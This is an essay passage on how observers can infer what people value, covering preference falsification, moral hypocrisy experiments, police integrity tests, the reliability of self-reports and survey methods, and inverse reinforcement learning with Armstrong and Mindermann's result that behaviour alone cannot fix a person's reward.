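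A disposition to report fraud is useless to an employer if it disappears whenever there is fraud to report. Whether the accountant ever had the disposition is a harder question, because her fear is part of her, whereas Martin's device is separate from the wire. The philosopher Sungho Choi holds that nothing can have a disposition that its own nature would remove in every test, while Randolph Clarke argues that this is possible. If Choi is right and she is the kind of person who would become too frightened to report any fraud, she was not disposed to report one even on the day she said she would. Clarke's view allows that she may have been, and that what she said about herself that day could have been true.

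## Testing people who know they are being tested

A person may change her behavior as soon as she thinks somebody is watching, unlike the wire in Martin's device, which changes when something touches it. If the accountant knows that a hiring panel will hear what she does, she may report a padded invoice she would otherwise ignore. A large enough reward for looking honest can make even a test that requires a sacrifice unreliable. If her colleagues despise informers, she may instead defend the director over lunch although she hates what he has done. So an observer who sees her act in front of other people needs to know what those people reward and punish.

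### Hiding a value from an audience

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a preference that differs from the one a person would reveal anonymously. He examines its causes and consequences in his 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*. One consequence is that a policy most people dislike can look popular, because each person hears only what others say in public and may conclude that few others share her view.

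Kuran's best-known case is the fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989. According to his article *Now out of Never*, it surprised the leaders, the protesters and outside observers because people had hidden their dislike of their governments and so misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed. On 9 October, thousands of people gathered on Karl Marx Square in Leipzig, East Germany. *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* points out that no group had organised the gathering. The government did not try to crush it, and a month later East Germans were dancing on the Berlin Wall.

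In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) had already explained how a trivial event might set off such a collapse. People hide their wish for change while the opposition looks weak. If it looks slightly stronger, a few of them come forward, which makes it look stronger still.

The same thing could happen in an accounts department. Suppose ten accountants all want a fraud reported, but nobody will go first. Two of them will speak up once one colleague has, a third once two have, a fourth once three have, and so on up to the tenth, who is waiting for the other nine. All ten stay silent. Then one of the first two gets a job offer elsewhere and stops being afraid. She speaks up, the other follows, and soon all ten have spoken. But if the third accountant had been waiting for three colleagues instead of two, only two people would have spoken up. An observer who judged the accountants by whether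 they spoke up would find ten brave ones in the first case and two in the second, although the only difference is that one accountant was waiting for one more colleague.

Late protests are also weak evidence of a person's values. Once nine colleagues have spoken out against a director, the tenth risks very little by joining them, and even someone who had always admired the director might do so to avoid standing out. For the same reason, going to Karl Marx Square in Leipzig in October 1989, when nobody knew whether the police would shoot, is stronger evidence than celebrating in Berlin a month later.

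### Flipping a coin and ignoring the result

The psychologist C. Daniel Batson, who had helped run the experiment with the seminary students and the man in the doorway, later studied people who want to look moral without giving anything up. In experiments he and his colleagues published in 1997, each student had to assign one of two tasks to themselves and the other to a second student, who did not exist. Correct answers on one task earned tickets for a prize draw. The other task was dull and earned nothing. The researchers said the second student would think that chance had decided. The instructions mentioned that most people considered it fairest to give both students an equal chance, for example by flipping a coin, and the researchers supplied one. Each student then made the decision alone.

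About half the students flipped the coin. If they had all followed the result, about half of them would have got the better task, but around 90% took it, much the same proportion as among the students who did not flip. Assuming that everyone who won the flip accepted the result, about 50 in every 100 students who flipped won the better task fairly, and the other 40 who took it had lost, so about four in five of the losers ignored the coin.

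Students could have told themselves that they had misremembered which side was whose, or that the first flip was only for practice. In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) considered whether people might keep a good opinion of themselves by misperceiving what they had done as moral, or by avoiding any comparison with their standards. Labelling the sides of the coin made the result harder to misread but did not make the students fairer. They were fairer when they faced a mirror. The table gives the share of students who took the better task.

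| | Mirror facing away | Mirror facing the student |
|---|---|---|
| **Flipped the coin** | about 85% | 50% |
| **Did not flip it** | about 85% | 62% |

The students in front of the mirror were alone, so they were not performing for another person. Seeing themselves seems to have made it harder to ignore the gap between what they thought was fair and what they were about to do. The groups were small, however, and I doubt that seeing herself in a mirror would lead the accountant to report the director.

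Students who had flipped the coin and taken the better task also rated their conduct as more moral than students who had taken it without flipping. In a 2002 article, also called *Moral hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and Chen tested whether the higher ratings came from students who had won the flip fairly rather than from those who had cheated, and found no support for that explanation. They also did not find that students cheated because they were not thinking about the standard of fairness.

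Lönnqvist, Irlenbusch and Walkowitz (2014) found similar behaviour with money in three studies of 256 people who had to divide a sum with someone else. People were willing to let a supposedly fair coin decide only if they could fudge the result. This supports Batson's finding but makes his explanation less certain. He argues in *Moral masquerades* (2008) that people who want to appear moral without making the sacrifices that being moral requires must deceive themselves to succeed fully. But someone who accepts the coin only when she can cheat seems to know in advance what she may do.

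A more charitable interpretation is that the students, having read that most people thought a coin flip was fairest, may have gone along with this without believing that they owed a stranger an equal chance at a prize draw. Few people outside a laboratory flip a coin before taking the better seat on a train. On this interpretation, the students had professed a value because somebody suggested it, and dropping it when it became inconvenient did not betray a value they held.

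An observer should give little credit for a gesture that a person can quietly take back. An accountant, for example, might ask for an internal review of the sales figures, knowing that the director's closest friend will carry it out. If the review finds nothing, she can feel that she has done her duty, and her colleagues may agree.

### Blaming others

Condemning other people's misconduct is another easy way to look moral. In *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (Contreras-Huerta, Yu and colleagues, 2025), 61 people chose between earning more money while a stranger received more electric shocks and earning less while the stranger received fewer. At least a week later, they rated how blameworthy it was to choose the more harmful option, not knowing that these were the same choices they had faced. People scored high on "hypocritical blame" if they condemned choices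 that they would probably have made themselves. Of the participants, 97% showed at least some hypocritical blame.

The participants also decided whether to squeeze a handle, sometimes quite hard, to earn money for themselves or for another stranger. People with higher scores were less willing to work for the stranger, especially when the work was easy and the reward large, but they worked for themselves about as readily as anyone else. Even when they agreed to help the stranger, they squeezed less hard.

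Contreras-Huerta and colleagues think many of these participants sincerely held the standards they applied to others but were more sensitive to the burden of living up to them. Most participants often helped, whatever their score, and earlier research on the same group had found that those with higher scores felt more guilt and conflict while choosing. The study did not directly test whether anyone was being deceptive. It also does not show that harsh critics in general are reluctant to help, because the score depended partly on how participants themselves had behaved. It does suggest that if the accountant had spoken at the training day with special contempt for people who hide fraud, this would not have guaranteed that she would report fraud herself.

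### Staging a temptation

If people behave differently when they know about a test, one remedy is not to tell them. Police forces do this with integrity tests, in which investigators secretly stage an opportunity for misconduct and watch what an officer does. *Police Integrity Testing* (2020), a guide from DCAF, a Geneva foundation that advises governments on policing, traces the practice to an early 1970s inquiry into police corruption in New York.

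Investigators use targeted tests on officers already under suspicion. If a colleague says that an officer steals from crime scenes, they may stage a burglary, leave valuables in view and send the officer there. Random tests involve whichever officer turns up. In one, an actor gets stopped for speeding and offers the traffic officer a bribe, and investigators check whether the officer refuses it and whether he reports the offer.

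According to DCAF, police in New South Wales carried out 90 tests in 1999, and 37% ended in failure. New York's police carried out 486 tests in 2002, and 54 officers failed. These figures do not show that officers in New South Wales were more corrupt, because Australian forces were then testing officers already under suspicion. In New York, only about a quarter of the tests were targeted, according to *Law Enforcement* (1998), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO.

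A pass is harder to interpret than a failure. New York's official monitor reviewed tests from 1998 and 1999 and found that the random ones had become so routine that officers might recognise them. The police department replied that its tests were realistic and that even easily recognised tests would deter misconduct, according to the Commission to Combat Police Corruption's *Fifth Annual Report of the Commission* (2001). Other officers passed without appearing to notice the cash, drugs or other bait. This happened in 15 of 40 random tests that consultants reviewed in 1996, and some of those officers never got out of the car.

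Suppose that 10 out of 100 officers would steal cash if they thought nobody was watching, and that 8 of those 10 recognise the test and leave the cash alone. Two officers fail and 98 pass, including those 8. Passing the test therefore lowers the chance that an officer would steal only from 10% to about 8%.

GAO reports that the consultants found random testing to be a poor way of identifying corrupt officers or measuring corruption, though it did reveal what training patrol officers needed. The department also wanted every officer to believe that any assignment might be a test, an aim it called "omnipresence". Police officials told GAO that officers greatly overestimated the number of random tests and that the program was deterring misconduct, but the consultants had not examined whether it did.

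Deterring a thief may not take many tests. Suppose an officer with no scruples finds $1,000 and thinks there is one chance in 200 that it is bait. If failing a test would end a career worth $200,000 to him, taking the money has an average gain of 0.995 × $1,000 = $995 and an average loss of 0.005 × $200,000 = $1,000, so he leaves it. That may satisfy the public, which wants officers not to steal and need not care why, but someone who wants to know what the officer values has learned almost nothing. Glaucon's ring made a man certain that nobody could see him. Making officers believe that any situation could be a test does the reverse, and the more firmly they believe it, the less each honest act reveals about their values.

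### Whether such tests are fair

One objection is that staged temptations are entrapment, which roughly means that an official induces someone to commit a crime they would not otherwise have committed. American federal courts ask whether the defendant was already disposed to commit the crime. Some states ask instead whether the police's actions would have led a normally law-abiding person to commit it. Merely providing an opportunity usually isn't entrapment under either test. In one New York case, without any urging, an officer took $20 from the car of an undercover officer who was pretending to be drunk.

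City Journal describes a New York program in which undercover officers insulted police and tried to bait them into violence. Only four officers failed in about 90 staged incidents over a year, even though the tests usually targeted officers thought to have short tempers. The officers may have controlled themselves better than their superiors had feared, or some may have guessed they were being tested.

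Much like the observer, the federal courts want to know what the person was disposed to do before anyone interfered. A test with an unrealistic temptation cannot show this. If the accountant's employer had an actor offer her £5 million to hide a fraud, her acceptance would be weak evidence of how she would respond to the sums that crooked directors really offer. DCAF wants the law to forbid tests that induce officers to commit crimes they would otherwise not commit, and defenders of testing can add that the temptation should resemble what officers meet at work.

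Even a realistic test may tempt someone who would otherwise never have faced the choice. Nagel's emigrant avoided his test by moving to Argentina, and an integrity test can take away that kind of luck. An officer who would have retired with a clean record may lose his career over money that his own department left for him to find. Defenders can reply that police come across loose cash and drugs so often that one more temptation makes little difference, and that a targeted test only repeats a situation in which the officer has allegedly stolen before. This defense is reasonable for police but much weaker for accountants, most of whom will never discover a major fraud unless their employer stages one as a test.

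Tests can also hurt people. After the New South Wales tests, three officers were dismissed and ten resigned, which defenders would count as a success. But people who pass may suffer too. If the false sales had been a test, the accountant would have lost six months' sleep over an invented problem, and she could reasonably be furious even if the company then promoted her. At the end of the Book of Job, God gives Job twice his former wealth but does not bring back the ten children who died in the test. Officers might also use tests to discredit their rivals. To guard against this, DCAF proposes training the investigators and having an outside committee supervise them.

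People who learn that their employer has been staging temptations may stop trusting it. DCAF says random tests are worse for morale than targeted ones, which officers tend to see as fairer. The usual reply, that honest people have nothing to fear, assumes that good people reliably pass, which the evidence on fear and haste gives us reason to doubt. An Australian force gave this reply in nearly the same words in a publicity campaign, and in Police Magazine's *Baltimore Officers to Face Integrity Tests, New Commissioner Says* (2018), the city's police commissioner promises that "the good officers have nothing to worry about."

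A better reply is that some mistrust may be healthy where officers cover up for one another. DCAF says that internal reports of corruption rose by 58% after Moldova introduced integrity tests, and it attributes the rise to a weaker code of silence. In New York, officers reported more attempted bribes. Some may have come to care more about corruption, but an officer who suspects that a bribe is a test has to report it to pass, and the public benefits either way.

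Who gets tested also matters. *Evaluation Report Hungary* (2023), by GRECO, the Council of Europe's anti-corruption body, found that integrity tests had curbed petty corruption in Hungary's public administration and in its border and traffic police. But most of the country's anti-corruption measures targeted low and mid-level officials, and the rules for ministers and other top officials were very weak. A company would have the same problem if it secretly tested its accountants but never its directors.

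Police officers can arrest people and use force, so the public has an unusually strong reason to check on them. Friends and spouses have less justification for testing each other. If a woman pays a stranger to flirt with her husband, she may learn that he is faithful, but he may leave her when he finds out about the test.

### When anything might be a test

Suppose the accountant's company had announced that it would sometimes plant false invoices. When she found the director's invented sales, she would have wondered whether they were real. If she thought they were planted, she could have reported them to please the company, without fear that the director would retaliate. She could also have ignored them, even if she cared about fraud, because no investor was being cheated. The students who faced the caged mice had similar doubts.

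A devout accountant who believes God sees every entry she makes never thinks her choices are unobserved. The Adversary in the Book of Job would say she is honest only for the reward, and her conduct can't prove him wrong as long as she believes God wants her to be honest. An observer would learn more from a case where she thinks God wants her to be dishonest. The same applies to someone who suspects her employer is testing her. If she believes the company is looking for loyalty and reports the director's misconduct anyway, she is probably not doing it to pass.

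Unplanned events avoid some of these difficulties and raise no question of entrapment. A person may still suspect a test, but the suspicion becomes less plausible as the event gets bigger. A company might plant one false invoice, but it would hardly deceive its own auditors and shareholders for months to test one accountant. In this respect a real crisis is better evidence than a small staged temptation. It also helps if the person acted in secret. The accountant told nobody that she had copied the invoices, so she was not trying to impress anyone, although she may have wanted to protect herself.

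However, the observer has to be in a position to notice such events. The Oakland Office of the Inspector General's *Compliance Inspection* (2025) examines the only integrity test that police in Oakland, California, completed in 2024. Investigators secretly followed an officer, without staging anything, to see whether the officer would do what somebody had alleged. They watched only five times, always on the same two days of the week and never after 8 p.m. One session lasted 20 minutes, and in another they lost sight of the officer twice. They recorded a pass, which the inspector general considered unsupported. The department knew of nobody who had ever failed an integrity test.

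An observer of the accountant might do better to look through old ledgers. Suppose that four years ago, long before anyone doubted her, she noticed the company had underpaid a small supplier by £300. The supplier had not complained and probably never would have. She corrected the payment and told nobody. This took her only ten minutes, so the observer can't infer from it whether she would give up her job to report a fraud, but she had no reason to expect credit for it.

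## How far people's words can be trusted

The observer could ask the accountant what she cares about instead of searching old ledgers. Her answer could cover frauds she has never come across and explain what she believed and what else she was weighing. She can also draw on years of conduct that nobody else saw. Researchers have tested how well such answers predict behaviour, but mostly for everyday matters such as exercise and diet.

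### What attitudes and intentions predict

In this research, an attitude is how favourably someone views a thing or an action, and an intention is a decision to act. Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, pooled 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and later behaviour. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change*, combine six meta-analyses and report averages of 0.30 for attitudes and 0.42 for intentions. If half of a group intends to do something and half does it, a correlation of 0.42 means that 71% of those who intended to do it did, compared with 29% of the others.

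Habit accounts for part of these correlations. Someone who already runs every week will probably both intend to run and do so. When researchers allowed for past behaviour, the correlations fell to 0.14 for attitudes and 0.22 for intentions. These lower figures may be a better guide to the accountant's case, because the accountant had never reported a fraud before.

Experiments can show whether intentions change behaviour. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, gathered 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour changed by 0.36. So a training day might improve accountants' behaviour only about half as much as it improves their intentions.

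Attitudes predict behaviour better when people are certain of them, keep them over time and have direct experience of the matter. Intentions also predict behaviour better when they are stable. In research by Mark Conner and Gaston Godin, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people whose intentions were relatively stable, and at 0.27 among people whose intentions were less stable. Difficulty and social pressure weaken the link between attitudes and behaviour. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005), which pooled 797 studies, reports a correlation of 0.41 when difficulty and pressure are average, and 0.30 when both are one standard deviation higher.

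Most of this is reason to doubt what the accountant said at the training day. She had no experience of fraud, two years passed before she found any, and reporting it was hard. An observer could have learned more by asking her several times over those two years. Asking how she would feel sitting opposite the director afterwards might also have helped. Conner and Norman report that attitudes about how pleasant an action is predict behaviour better than attitudes about how beneficial it is.

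### Questionnaires against gambles

Many economists prefer to measure people's willingness to take risks by watching them gamble with real money rather than by asking them. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) compared the two approaches. In Basel and Berlin, 1,507 adults filled in questionnaires about their attitudes to risk, completed eight laboratory tasks, most of them for money, and reported how often they did risky things such as smoking and gambling. Six months later, 109 of them repeated all the measures. The table gives average correlations.

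| | With questionnaires | With laboratory tasks | With the same measure six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questionnaires** | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| **Laboratory tasks** | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| **Reported risky activities** | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.65 |

The questionnaires were more stable than the tasks and more closely related to the risky activities. However, participants reported those activities themselves, so someone who liked to seem daring could have exaggerated in both reports. Frey and colleagues reply that in research on impulsivity, questionnaire scores also match acquaintances' descriptions of a person much better than task scores do.

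Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, confirmed the difference in stability with 358 measures and more than half a million respondents. But some questionnaires predict better than others. Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026), in *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, surveyed 760 people. Once the analysis included impulsivity and thrill-seeking, a general liking for risk no longer helped predict how often people took risks, but their attitudes to health and social risks still did. A question about confronting a superior may therefore be more useful than one about courage in general.

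In *How people know their risk preference*, Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues (2020) investigated why such simple questions work. They asked people in Germany to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and over 3,000 then described what they had been thinking of. Many recalled investments, career changes and relationships, but few mentioned gambling, the standard laboratory test. Among those who mentioned a risk that the researchers could classify, 53% clearly described risks they had taken and only 2% described risks they had avoided. Other people read these descriptions, typically about ten words long, and guessed each writer's rating. Their guesses correlated with the real ratings at 0.27.

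The respondents inferred their preferences from their past choices, as an economist would, but they also knew which risks they had taken willingly and which they regretted. So the observer should ask what the accountant had in mind when she said she would report fraud. Her words are much stronger evidence if she was remembering how she once challenged a manager and lost a promotion over it than if she was remembering a film about a whistleblower. She could also have made the story up. Arslan and colleagues warn that applicants for a job as a financial manager could lie about their appetite for risk, and the accountant may have had a similar reason to lie, because she was speaking in front of her employer.

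### Why tasks and questionnaires disagree

Dang, King and Inzlicht, in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, point out that similar gaps appear in research on self-control, empathy and creativity. One explanation is that psychologists designed many laboratory tasks to produce the same effect in everyone. In the Stroop task, for example, people have to name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed. Nearly everyone is slower when the word "green" is in red ink, and by a similar amount. This makes the task good at demonstrating the effect but bad at telling people apart, because

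reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance).

Low reliability then hides any link between two measures:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other).

If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and a task has a reliability of 0.3, a true correlation of 0.5 between what they measure will show up as an observed correlation of only 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.24.

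For risk, however, unreliability doesn't seem to be the main explanation. The gap remained when Frey and colleagues corrected for it, and Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed.

Dang and colleagues also argue that tasks and questionnaires measure different things. On a task, people usually show how well they can do in an artificial situation when they try, while on a questionnaire they report what they usually do. In one study, people with manipulative, narcissistic or psychopathic traits did no worse than others on tests of empathy but described themselves as less empathetic. They seem able to understand other people's feelings but not inclined to. Similarly, an accountant might spot every false invoice in an exam but ignore her director's false invoices at work.

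A weak correlation therefore doesn't show that people's descriptions of themselves are false, though some are. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* reports that people who said they monitored their own thinking closely tended to be worse at telling which of their answers to reasoning problems were right. Asking someone else can help. In *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students*, a study of French students at schools in low-income areas, the questionnaires that teachers filled in correlated most strongly with the students' behaviour and school results, although researchers had expected them to do worst. The accountant's colleagues may know things about her that she doesn't.

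### How much people exaggerate

Hypothetical bias is economists' term for the difference between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) found a median ratio of stated to actual payments of 1.35 in 28 studies, so people who said they would pay £135 typically paid £100. In a few cases the ratio was far higher. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2019) combined 77 studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average, and by more for expensive products.

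These figures are much smaller than the nearly sevenfold gap between predicted and actual reporting in the Amsterdam experiment. An observer also cannot take a fifth off a promise to report a fraud, because the accountant will either report it or not.

People can also exaggerate how much they would pay but still be accurate about what matters to them. Until 2003, some Swiss towns sent citizens a leaflet about each foreigner applying for citizenship and let them vote on each application by secret ballot. In a study published in 2015, the political scientists Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto asked Swiss voters to choose between invented applicants in a survey. They compared how much characteristics such as country of origin affected the survey choices and the real votes. When the survey showed two applicants side by side, its estimates were within about two percentage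 points of the real effects on average.

This result is impressive, because people could easily have hidden their prejudices in a survey. But real voters gave up nothing by accepting or rejecting an applicant, so it does not show that people are equally accurate about what they would sacrifice. It also covers only how much each characteristic influenced voters, not how many applicants they would accept overall. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) shows that accuracy about one does not guarantee accuracy about the other. For example, accountants might correctly predict what share of them would report a fraud, but wrongly think that the size of the fraud would make no difference.

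### Warning people about exaggeration

The simplest remedy is to tell people about the problem before asking them anything. In the original version, from 1999, researchers described the bias, suggested reasons for it and asked people to answer as if they really had to pay. In a recent survey, researchers told people that 80% of participants in an earlier study had said they would buy a product, but only 43% bought it. Such warnings are meant for people who answer carelessly because they have forgotten what else they need the money for.

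Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, found 12 studies that tested a warning and published its wording. Three found that the warning worked, five found that it did not, and four had mixed results. Some of the successes are hard to interpret. In one, shoppers who had read a warning offered less for chicken, but nobody had to buy any, so their offers may have been too low. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, analysed 131 studies and were more optimistic about warnings. They also found that emphasising the importance of honest answers reduced the gap by 95%, according to Quality Assurance Magazine's *Consumer spending surveys may not tell real story*.

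A warning also fails if people think it applies only to others, as Mazzocco's readers seem to have thought about Milgram's result. If the trainer had told the accountants how few students in Amsterdam reported the experimenter, each might have concluded that her colleagues were less brave than they sounded, without doubting herself.

### Making one answer binding at random

Another technique gives people a reason not to exaggerate. Suppose an observer asks the accountant 20 questions about how much of various sums she would give to the victims of a fraud, then draws one question at random and carries out her answer. Since any answer might be carried out, she risks losing money she wanted to keep if she exaggerates. The observer has to pay for only one of the 20 answers. Fitzgerald recommends that experiments keep using real stakes, whether for every choice or for some chosen at random.

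But the random draw also makes it cheaper to look generous. Promising £100 in answer to one of the 20 questions costs the accountant only £5 on average, while the observer may admire her for it whether or not he draws that question. If his admiration is worth £30 to her, she will make the promise even if she cares nothing for the victims, though she would not if she were certain to pay. The technique therefore works better when nobody can connect the answers to her.

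Making answers binding is also impractical when the stakes are very high, since no decent researcher would end someone's career because of a random draw. A binding answer also removes the need for courage later. Suppose the accountant could sign a form at the training day that would automatically report any fraud she found to the regulator. Signing it would be good evidence of what she wanted when she was calm, but not of whether she could send the report herself when she was afraid.

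### Hiding each person's answer

People may also lie because they fear being judged. A list experiment lets them admit something without revealing it to the researcher. Suppose a professional body wants to know how many accountants have kept quiet about a fraud. It randomly divides 1,000 accountants into two groups of 500 and gives the first group four statements:

- I have changed employers in the last five years.
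- I have worked past midnight to meet a deadline.
- I have failed a professional exam.
- I have a relative who is an accountant.

The second group gets the same list plus "I have kept quiet about a fraud at work." Everyone says only how many statements are true of them, not which ones. If the first group averages 1.9 and the second averages 2.2, the extra statement must account for the difference, so about 30% of accountants have kept quiet:

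2.2 − 1.9 = 0.3.

If only 12% admit it when asked directly, the other 18% have presumably been hiding it.

This privacy makes the estimate much less precise. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 18% to 42%. If all 1,000 accountants had answered a direct question honestly, the margin would have been about 3 points.

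The method also protects people less well if every statement is true of them, because answering "five" gives them away. If 5% of the second group are in this position and all say "four" instead, the estimate falls from 30% to 25%. Because the method hides individual answers, the observer can use it to estimate how common such silence is, but not to find out whether this accountant kept quiet. The estimate is still a useful starting point for judging her.

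### Rewarding answers that are more common than predicted

In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a way to reward honest answers that nobody can check. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. People score well when their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

score = ln(actual share giving the answer / predicted share).

The predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. People also earn points for predicting accurately.

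The method works because people tend to treat their own experience as evidence about others. Suppose all accountants start out thinking that either 60% or 20% of them have kept quiet about a fraud, and that the two figures are equally likely. Someone who has kept quiet will now think there is a 75% chance that the higher figure is right, so she predicts 50%. Someone who hasn't will think there is only a one-in-three chance, so she predicts 33%. If everyone else answers honestly, they can expect these scores on average:

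| | Expected score for "I have kept quiet" | Expected score for "I have not" |
|---|---|---|
| **She has kept quiet** | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| **She has not kept quiet** | −0.28 | 0.05 |

For example, if 60% have kept quiet, the group will predict about 42.5%, and admitting it earns a score of ln(0.60 / 0.425) = 0.34. If only 20% have, the group will predict about 36%, and admitting it earns −0.59. Someone who has kept quiet thinks the first case is three times as likely as the second, so her expected score for admitting it is (0.75 × 0.34) − (0.25 × 0.59) = 0.11. Each accountant therefore does best by telling the truth.

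This method gives people a reason to be honest when they otherwise have no reason to answer carefully, or have only a mild wish to look good. It depends on people starting from similar beliefs, expecting others to be honest and trusting a formula that few of them will understand. The reward must also outweigh whatever they fear, so a £10 bonus won't persuade the accountant to admit something she could lose her licence for.

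### Honest answers that are wrong

These techniques can make people's words match their beliefs, but none would have helped if the accountant sincerely and wrongly believed at the training day that she would report a fraud. Prelec's method rewards people for saying what they believe, so she would have given the same answer. In a list experiment, she would have counted "I would report a fraud" as true. She could have accepted a warning about exaggeration and still thought she was not exaggerating, and she might gladly have made her answer binding.

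To correct it, she needed information she didn't have or hadn't thought about. The Cambridge experiment suggests that imagining the situation in detail might have helped. So might remembering what she did the last time someone powerful at work frightened her. If that had never happened, she had little to base her prediction on, however honestly she made it.

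## How a machine could infer human values, and what it cannot settle

Because people can be sincerely wrong about themselves, an observer might prefer to have a machine infer what the accountant values from what she does. Computer scientists have been developing methods for this since about 2000. Like economists, they face the difficulty that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. They also face a second difficulty that more observation cannot remove.

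### From behaviour back to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. The programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program instead observes someone's actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who published early algorithms for this in 2000, wanted to model how people and animals learn and to build machines that behave successfully in a particular field. Engineers have since used the method to guide self-driving vehicles in unfamiliar surroundings.

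If a machine correctly inferred what the accountant wanted, it might find her a safe way to report fraud, whereas copying her behavior would only teach it to keep quiet.

Nobody always picks the best option, so most methods assume only that people choose better options more often. In the usual formula, known as Boltzmann rationality, the probability that a person chooses option c is proportional to

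exp(β × U(c)).

Here U(c) is how much she values the option, and β is how reliably she picks the better one. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and if it is very large she almost always chooses the best. Suppose a machine watches the accountant come across ten small irregularities, and she ignores eight of them. The odds of her ignoring one are 4 to 1, so

β × (U(ignoring) − U(reporting)) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

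She values ignoring an irregularity more than reporting it, by 1.39 if β is 1 and by 0.69 if β is 2.

But the ten choices don't reveal β. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), designers have to set β in most current methods that assign probabilities to different rewards. In tests on simple simulated grids, setting it slightly too low was better than setting it too high. A machine that overestimates how reliably people choose may treat a mistake as something they wanted.

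### Mistakes with a pattern

The formula treats errors as random, but many people make the same mistake repeatedly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program that allowed only for random error could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

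They wrote a program that also allows for false beliefs and temptation. It models temptation by shrinking the value of delayed rewards. In the simplest version, a reward d days away shrinks to 1/(1 + d) of its value. Someone who discounts like this would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 feels like $55. But she would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, because these feel like $3.44 and $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

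In an invented example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, but it passes a doughnut shop and she eats there instead. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she could have gone to an identical shop nearer her starting point. The program infers that either she acts very erratically or she prefers the café and failed to foresee the temptation. Beth, another invented character, takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

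In a further test, a character ate doughnuts on two trips and went to the café on one, taking Beth's detour. The program gave a 59% probability that this character preferred the café, and only 54% of 50 people who saw the same trips agreed. The characters were imaginary, so Evans and colleagues could compare the program's answers only with other people's opinions, not with what anyone really wanted.

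The accountant's deleted emails resemble Alice's walk towards the café. A program that modelled fear might infer that she wants to report the director, while one that modelled only random error would treat the drafts as mistakes. But Evans and colleagues had to specify in advance how temptation affects people, and somebody would have to do the same for fear.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Could a machine discover for itself which acts are mistakes? Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it could not do so from behaviour alone. They divide the explanation of a person's conduct into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. Her policy, π, is what she would do in every possible situation. A planner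 and a reward explain her behaviour if

p(R) = π.

They also suppose that the machine already has a perfect description of π, so it can predict without any tests whether the accountant would use an anonymous hotline and what she would do if her son were insured elsewhere. Even so, for any reward, some planner produces exactly her behaviour. The proof is that one possible planner ignores the reward and always outputs π.

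That planner is absurd, but more natural explanations can also be impossible to tell apart. Suppose the accountant keeps quiet if reporting would cost her job, but reports if a hotline hides her name or if she is losing her job anyway. The table gives three explanations. Each entry compares the value of what she does with that of the alternative.

| | She prefers her salary and plans well | She values honesty and is ruled by fear | Everything is reversed |
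|---|---|---|---|
| **Value of keeping her job** | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| **Value of reporting** | 1 | 20 | −1 |
| **How she chooses** | Takes the best option | Takes the best option that won't cost her job, if there is one | Takes the worst option |
| **Reporting would cost her job: she stays silent** | 10 against 1 | 10 against 20, but only silence is safe | −10 against −1 |
| **A hotline hides her name: she reports** | 11 against 10 | 30 against 10 | −11 against −10 |
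| **She will lose her job anyway: she reports** | 1 against 0 | 20 against 0 | −1 against 0 |

All three explanations predict the same acts, but a machine trying to give her what she wants would act differently under each. If she prefers her salary, it should help her keep quiet. If she is ruled by fear, it should send the report for her, even though she would lose her job. If everything is reversed, it should get her dismissed and hide the fraud.

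Her conversation with her sister doesn't settle what she values, because speaking is also behaviour. The machine could account for it by adding to its model that she enjoys sounding honest to her sister, or that fear stops her from acting but not from talking. Human observers learn something from the hotline because they already assume that fear stops affecting behaviour once the danger has gone. Without some such assumption, they could not tell a frightened accountant from one who cares about honesty only when it is safe.

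### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They show that three useless pairs, each combining a set of values with a way of choosing actions, are close to the simplest possible explanations.

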